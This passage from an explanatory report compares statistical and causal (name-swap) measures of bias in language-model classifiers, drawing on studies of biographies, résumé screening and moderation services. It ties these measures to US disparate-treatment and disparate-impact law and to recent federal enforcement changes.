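| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 points |

This gap extends demographic parity to many labels, so even a perfect classifier would not score zero. According to counts from Eshuijs and colleagues, nurses make up about 9.4% of the women in the full data set and 0.8% of the men. Nurses alone would give a perfect classifier a gap of at least 8.6 points, and other unbalanced occupations would add to it. Some of Gemma2-9B's 23.5-point gap must reflect real differences between the jobs women and men have.

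The model with the smallest gap was right only 28.7% of the time. Labelling everyone a professor would give an accuracy of 30.0% and no gap. The same thing happened with toxic comments. Kher and colleagues compared 56 older language models on 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people. The gap in positive predictions ranged from 0 to 76.1 points. Four models had a gap of zero, and all four were 70.6% accurate. A model that never answered "toxic" would get the same result, since 29.4% of the comments were toxic.

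### Asking the model to be fair

*Bi-Directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured true positive gaps on a smaller version of the biographies. With an ordinary prompt, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men. The paper also tested three prompts meant to reduce bias. The table gives the overall difference in true positive rates between women and men, and the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations, both in percentage points.

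| Prompt | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Overall gap | Root mean square | Llama 3.2: accuracy | Overall gap | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 6.05 | 28.50 | 71.5% | 4.50 | 25.61 |
| Tells the model to be fair | 73.7% | 7.30 | 28.85 | 70.5% | 5.38 | 30.88 |
| Asks which answers rest on invalid assumptions | 76.5% | 5.54 | 25.87 | 70.7% | 5.44 | 30.23 |
| Steers the model using a causal account of bias | 77.1% | 5.72 | 30.41 | 54.9% | 1.20 | 29.08 |

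Telling the models to be fair slightly widened both gaps in both models, but the study gives no margins of error, and changes of about a point may be due to chance. With the causal prompt, Llama 3.2's overall gap fell to 1.20 points, but its accuracy fell by more than 16 points and the gaps within occupations grew. The overall gap probably fell because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

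Lin and colleagues had more success by changing the model itself. They gave it sentences that differed only in the group they named, found the neurons in its final layer that contributed most to the different answers, and fixed those neurons at a constant value. Llama 3.1's overall gap fell to 1.39 points and its root mean square to 6.53, with an accuracy of 71.2%. The method uses a kind of causal test to find the neurons, yet it sharply reduced a statistical gap, which augmentation had failed to do for BERT. The same biographies produced the lower figure, which suggests that small groups in the test data explain little of the original 28.50. Lin and colleagues did not swap words in the biographies, so the method's effect on the causal gap in that data is unknown. The repair requires access to the model's internal values, which most people who use a model through a company's website don't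 have.

A model's developer can also widen the gap unintentionally. Proskurina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on human-written biographies and then repeatedly on biographies it had written itself. After four rounds on its own text, its score for unequal true positive rates had risen from 13.18 to 20.37, even though its accuracy had also risen slightly, from 80.1% to 81.9%.

### The same biographies with 470 first names

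An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) ran a causal test in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each of the 28 occupations, with names and pronouns already removed. They put each of 470 first names into every biography and asked four language models for the occupation, which took 28 × 270 × 470 = 3,553,200 prompts per model.

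For each occupation, every name appeared in the same 270 biographies, so any difference in true positive rate between two names must come from the names. An and colleagues calculated the correlation between how female a name is, based on American birth records, and its true positive rate. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors, who are 24% female in the data, and +0.68 for dietitians, who are 93% female. In both occupations, names typical of the majority gender made a correct answer more likely. The result for pastors is in the same direction as the causal gap in Chen and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier.

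For one dietitian's biography, the model predicted "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. The biography mentions the author's pregnancy, so some of the name swaps produced an unlikely text.

An and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction in each model's internal representation that corresponds to gender, and measured how far each name lay along it. A reliable internal measure of bias would let an auditor skip millions of prompts, but this one predicted bias only in part. For each occupation, they correlated the measure with the probability that the model gave the right answer, and compared the result with the correlation based on true positive rates. Across occupations, the two agreed moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama 3.1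 and 0.76 for Mistral-7B). But the internal measure missed biases for nurses and journalists and wrongly indicated them for physicians and accountants, so the word-substitution test remains the safer guide.

### Why one study's gap cannot be subtracted from another's

Lin and colleagues report a statistical gap for Llama 3.1 on biographies, and An and colleagues report a name effect for a version of the same model on the same collection. Subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful measure of the composition difference.

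A correlation measures how closely the true positive rate follows the gender of the name, not how much the rate changes. It could be close to 1 whether the rate rose steadily from 80% for the most male names to 81% for the most female ones, or from 60% to 90%. Proskurina and colleagues' score is hard to interpret for a different reason: it averages the squares of the gaps, so its meaning depends on the units they used. A score of 10.32 could mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points if they squared percentage points, or about 32 if they squared fractions and multiplied the average by 100.

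Even when the units match, the texts and prompts differ. An and colleagues used biographies with no pronouns and equal numbers of women and men. Their model chose among occupations in response to a prompt from earlier research, and a different prompt might have produced different gaps. The middle term of the two-part identity cancels only if both parts come from the same experiment.

No study seems to have reported both gaps for biographies with one prompted model, as Chen and colleagues did for BERT. Both could be calculated from An and colleagues' answers by comparing women's biographies with women's names against men's biographies with men's names, and then exchanging the names. An and colleagues averaged over all 270 biographies, which hides the composition difference.

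The available software may encourage auditors to measure only one gap. *LangFair* (2025), a package for testing language models, offers counterfactual measures for generated text and recommendations, but only ordinary group measures for classification. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that common fairness toolkits are designed for labelled data from a real population and do not support matched pairs of résumés. The paper therefore uses language models to write the résumés, varying one protected attribute at a time.

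### Résumés that differ only in the name

Most résumé audits follow Bertrand and Mullainathan's design, with a language model in place of the employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. If a model treated the two candidates differently in 10% of the pairs, the signed gap would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because four pairs share each posting.

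*Bias in the Tails* (2026) varied race and gender together, using 320 first names from eight groups, such as Hispanic women and Asian men. Within each racial group, the male and female versions of a candidate had the same surname, so only the first name could cause a difference between them.

These audits can report selection rates for each group. Because both groups have identical qualifications by design, the difference between the rates measures the causal gap, even though it looks like a statistical one. The rates do not show how the model would treat the applicants an employer actually gets, whose education and experience may differ between groups.

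### Separating names from qualifications

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) come closest to measuring both gaps on one set of texts. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations so that the groups differ as they do in the American population. Age, gender, race, education and state of residence come from a national survey, and years of experience come from a second. First names depend on gender and age, and surnames depend on race. Fixed rules turn each profile into a résumé, which a model scores against a job description.

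Yu and colleagues divide the effect of a protected attribute on the score by the path it takes. They call the path through education and experience the business necessity path, and the path through names and addresses the redlining path, after the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods. Any remaining effect is direct.

An invented example shows how this relates to the two gaps. The table gives a model's average scores out of 100 when there is no direct effect and the groups do not differ in age or other background factors.

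| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 70 | 74 |
| Men's qualifications | 65 | 70 |

Women's résumés as written score 70 and so do men's, so the statistical gap is zero. Changing men's names and addresses to women's costs 4 points with the women's qualifications (70 − 74) and 5 points with the men's (65 − 70). Yu and colleagues average the two, because neither order of making the changes is more correct, and the redlining effect is −4.5. The women's better qualifications add 5 points with women's names (70 − 65) and 4 with men's (74 − 70), an average of +4.5. The parts add up to zero:

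Statistical gap = redlining effect + business necessity effect = −4.5 + 4.5 = 0

This is the same two-part identity, with names and addresses as the identity words. The redlining effect is the average causal gap, with equal weight given to women's and men's texts, and the business necessity effect is the composition difference.

Yu and colleagues evaluated four language models and four models that read images of résumés, and identified five patterns of discrimination that aggregate measures miss. This is evidence that the split occurs in prompted models as well as in trained classifiers. It is less direct than Chen and colleagues' evidence, because the researchers estimated the effects from the scores of the original résumés, using a statistical model and an assumed causal graph, and did not score each résumé again with a new name. Fixed rules produce the résumés, so an auditor could check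 the estimates by changing the names and having the evaluated models score the résumés again.

The composition difference in this data set is also narrower than in real applications. Women and men with the same profile get the same kind of prose, so the test cannot detect whether a model reacts to modest wording or to mention of a women's society. First names do not depend on race, so the résumés lack the distinctively Black first names that other audits use, and the estimates may miss part of the effect of names.

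### When the answer changes by itself

Many language models choose their words partly at random, and this randomness affects a causal test most when the auditor counts how often a swap changes the answer.

Suppose a model recommends an interview in 60% of runs when a résumé has a man's name and in 50% when it has a woman's. With one run for each name, the answers will differ half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). But two runs with the same man's name will also differ 48% of the time, and two with the same woman's name 50% of the time. The swap therefore adds only 1 point to the average disagreement of 49%, although the real gap is 10 points. In general, if p and q are the two rates of recommendation:

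[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The extra disagreement is the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap adds only 1 point of disagreement, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging each version's rate over many runs and subtracting one average from the other recovers the full 10 points. Random answers also make a statistical gap in rates less precise, but they don't systematically raise or lower it.

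*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares differences between groups with differences within them. The test is meant for long answers, which it breaks into separate claims to measure how many two answers share. With ten prompts for each of two groups, it uses a t-test to compare the average similarity of 100 pairs of answers from different groups with that of 90 pairs from the same group. Each answer appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the t-test may make the result look more certain than it is.

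Rewording a résumé causes a similar problem even if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés presented a candidate's experience without changing the candidate's competence. Even the models that were best at ranking stronger candidates higher reversed a large fraction of their decisions. The study covers only open-weight models and 17 clusters of occupations, but it shows that a résumé audit needs reworded copies as a control, as Yang and colleagues' medical tests did.

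### Commercial moderation services

Online platforms often buy a ready-made classifier instead of writing their own prompts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, with more than five million queries. It compared error rates for texts about different groups and swapped identity words, so it has elements of both the statistical and the causal test. Some of the versions tested date from 2023, and the services may have changed since.

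Such an audit of 10,000 comments and one swapped copy of each would cost $8 at the listed price of Microsoft's service, $0.40 per 1,000 requests.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged too many texts related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate speech and insults that members of a group had reclaimed. All five also missed too much implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and group names, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

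Reliance on group names could explain both kinds of error. A classifier that relies on them will flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that do not. A swap test can detect the false alarms, because replacing "black" with another word changes the score, but it cannot detect the misses, because those texts have no identity word to swap. For example, one sentence in the audit's data links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming any group. Comparing the share of hateful texts that a service misses for each targeted group would reveal the problem.

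## Which gap should count when the two tests disagree?

Suppose two companies each use a text classifier to decide which applicants to interview, and each has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. All the figures are invented.

The first company's filter ignores pronouns but selects 10% of applicants whose résumés mention a career break, compared with 50% of other applicants. Breaks appear on 40% of the women's résumés and 10% of the men's. The filter therefore selects 300 + 40 = 340 of the 1,000 women and 450 + 10 = 460 of the 1,000 men.

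The second company's filter lowers the score of any résumé that contains "she". The women who apply there have stronger qualifications on average, so the filter still selects 400 women and 400 men. If the women's résumés had "he" instead, it would select 480 of them.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career-break filter | 34% | 46% | −12 points | 0 |
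| Pronoun filter | 40% | 40% | 0 | −8 points |

Each filter passes one test and fails the other, and no further measurement can tell us which failure is worse.

### Using someone's group against them

One view is that the causal gap matters most, because it shows that the classifier uses group membership. Anthis and Veitch favour counterfactual fairness partly because it matches common intuitions and legal standards. Some of the women the pronoun filter rejected can complain that the same résumé with "he" in it would have earned them an interview. Equal totals do not resolve that complaint, since the interviews went to other women.

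Anthis and Veitch also argue for counterfactual fairness on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a company has performance records only for the people it hired, and it chose them partly by experience and partly by sex. The records are then a biased sample, like the bank's repayment data in the earlier example. Under Anthis and Veitch's assumptions, the counterfactually fair predictor that makes the fewest errors on these records is also the most accurate predictor possible on unbiased data. Their result does not cover records that mismeasure performance itself.

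The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses a similar ranking for employers. Its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) describes intentional discrimination as inherently more egregious than unintentional disparities from neutral policies.

The career-break filter is the obvious objection to putting causation first, because it has no causal gap and still turns away far more women. But people who put causation first can still reject the filter. It violates counterfactual fairness if some of these women would not have taken a break had they been men, though some critics doubt that there is an answer to what a woman would have done had she been a man.

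Ferrara also wants a decision process that does not depend on group membership, either directly or through proxies. One of his tests calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second classifier to predict the person's group from those contributions. For the career-break filter, this second classifier could predict "woman" whenever a break had lowered the score. It would be correct for 40% of the women and 90% of the men, or 65% overall. That is well above chance, so the filter would fail the test.

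### Looking at who gets the interview

The opposing view is that the statistical gap matters most, because people bear its results whatever its cause. The Supreme Court took a position close to this in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both excluded more Black applicants. The Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The quotation appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for a much narrower reading of the law.

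By this standard, the career-break filter is worse. It selects 120 fewer women than men, whereas 80 women miss out on an interview at the other company because of the pronoun. De-Arteaga and colleagues' proof about occupations supports this standard, since a lower true positive rate shrinks a minority's share regardless of which words cause it. There is also a practical argument for statistical measures, which Carey and Wu note are fairly simple to calculate and usually need no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

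They also point out that such measures protect only the "average" member of a group. That does not help the 80 women. There is also more than one statistical gap to choose from. The news organisation ProPublica found that the false positive rates of COMPAS, the reoffending tool, differed by race, while other researchers found that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings can be correct, because a classifier cannot have equal error rates and be equally well calibrated for each group unless the groups have the same true rate of the outcome or the classifier makes no mistakes. Someone who says that results matter most therefore still has to choose between measures such as error rates and calibration.

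### Career breaks and driving licences

The first filter could instead screen applicants for a job driving a lorry, checking for a heavy-vehicle licence rather than a career break. If 60% of the women and 90% of the men have a licence, and the filter selects 50% of applicants with one and 10% of those without, it still selects 340 women and 460 men, and the causal gap is still zero. Ferrara's second classifier would still be right 65% of the time. Yet most people would accept a licence as a reason to prefer one driver to another, while many would object to penalising applicants for having taken time off.

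This supports a third view, held by Plečko and Bareinboim, that neither gap is enough without a judgement about which differences in content are legitimate grounds for a decision. In the Berkeley admissions case, they write, using gender directly would certainly be disallowed, but using an applicant's choice of department might be acceptable even though gender may influence that choice. A causal analysis can measure how much each route contributes to a gap, but it cannot establish which routes are acceptable. They leave that judgement to domain experts, social scientists, policymakers and lawyers.

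Another of Ferrara's methods tests whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for features that the auditor judges relevant to the task. The first filter passes if the auditor counts career breaks as relevant and fails otherwise. The pronoun filter fails whichever features the auditor lists, provided they include the qualifications that the filter considers, because it still ranks a woman below a man with the same qualifications.

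The third view is hard to apply because people with different interests will draw up different lists, and an employer could call almost anything relevant. Evidence about job performance helps, but if managers gave lower ratings to people who had taken breaks, breaks would appear to predict poor work. The third view is still the most convincing, because the licence filter and the career-break filter have identical figures but deserve different verdicts. A causal gap like the pronoun filter's is already a strong objection to a hiring tool, while a statistical gap is a reason to find out which words produce it and whether the job justifies using them.

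### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law has a rough counterpart to each test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse for one of these reasons. A common way to prove it, which Plečko and Bareinboim quote, is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group "would not have suffered the same fate". Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but excludes more people from one group, without an adequate business reason. The doctrine comes from Griggs, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The pronoun filter resembles disparate treatment, and the career-break filter resembles disparate impact.

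Anthis and Veitch give two Supreme Court cases as examples of causal language. In one, McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia used statistics on race and death sentences to argue that the state had violated the Constitution. The Court held that "disproportionate impact" was not enough and required evidence that racial considerations had played a part. In this report's terms, the Court did not accept a statistical gap as proof of a causal one.

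Bostock v. Clayton County (2020) concerned employees who lost their jobs for being gay or transgender. The Court applied a "but-for" test, under which a factor is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. It imagined two employees, both attracted to men, who were alike in every way except that one was a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of his firing.

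The reasoning resembles a word swap, and both require deciding what to hold fixed. Take the sentence "She and her wife moved to Ohio." A swap list that leaves "wife" alone produces "He and his wife", which changes the employee's sex and keeps the partner's, as the majority did. A list that also swaps "wife" for "husband" produces "He and his husband", which keeps sexual orientation the same, as the dissenting justices preferred. A classifier that penalised gay people might show a large gap on the first list and none on the second.

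### Where the parallel fails

A disparate-treatment claim usually depends on the employer's motive, which a word swap does not measure. A classifier can learn a penalty for "she" from old data without anyone at the company knowing. But an employer who chose career breaks as a criterion in order to exclude women would be discriminating intentionally, even if the causal gap were zero.

A disparate-impact claim, for its part, requires more than a statistical gap. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), most of the workers on an Alaskan salmon cannery's production lines were not white, and most of those in its other jobs were. The Supreme Court refused to accept the percentages alone and required the workers to identify the specific practice that had caused the imbalance. A case that goes to trial now has three steps, shown here for the career-break filter:

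1. The applicants show that the filter causes the lower selection rate for women.
2. The company shows that avoiding people with career breaks is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the company refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as a test of current skills.

Causation therefore matters in both doctrines, but the cause differs. A disparate-impact claim compares hiring with and without the filter, whereas the swap test keeps the filter and changes the applicant's pronouns. The second step is also the judgement about legitimate grounds that the third view requires. This is why the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, insists that the doctrine prohibits unjustified practices, not statistical disparities alone.

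Closing a gap can create a new legal problem. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. A company that closed the career-break filter's gap by adding points for "she" would face a similar objection. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts accepted this argument and applied it to sex, even removing career breaks from the filter to raise women's selection rate could be unlawful.

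### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and instructed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, including under Title VII. The order's rationale is that the doctrine all but forces employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

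The EEOC put this into practice on June 4, 2026, with a plan neither to start nor to continue disparate-impact litigation. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. In the Office's view, disparate impact should be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Office also presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. A company could probably defend the career-break filter under the Office's standard of justification, but might well lose under the older one from Griggs. The EEOC also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

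Other agencies dropped disparate-impact provisions from their rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department did so in December 2025 and the Interior Department in May 2026. The Transportation and Labor Departments followed in June and July, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools later in July.

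HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains that Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provision, that individuals can still sue under it and under state and local laws, and that the courts will decide whether the doctrine is constitutional. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, describes a lawsuit against the EEOC over its policy of closing disparate-impact complaints. The firm doubts that the case will change the agency's priorities but sees an opening for private lawsuits over hiring software.

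### What a New York City audit would report

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's 2023 rule specifies a statistical measure called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, this is one category's selection rate divided by the rate for the category selected most often. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

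The career-break filter would have an impact ratio of 34/46 = 0.74 for women. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators have long used as a rough sign of disparate impact, although the city's rule sets no pass mark. The licence filter would also get 0.74, because the calculation does not include qualifications. The pronoun filter would get 1.00, the best possible result, because the rule does not require the auditor to change any words and run the tool again.
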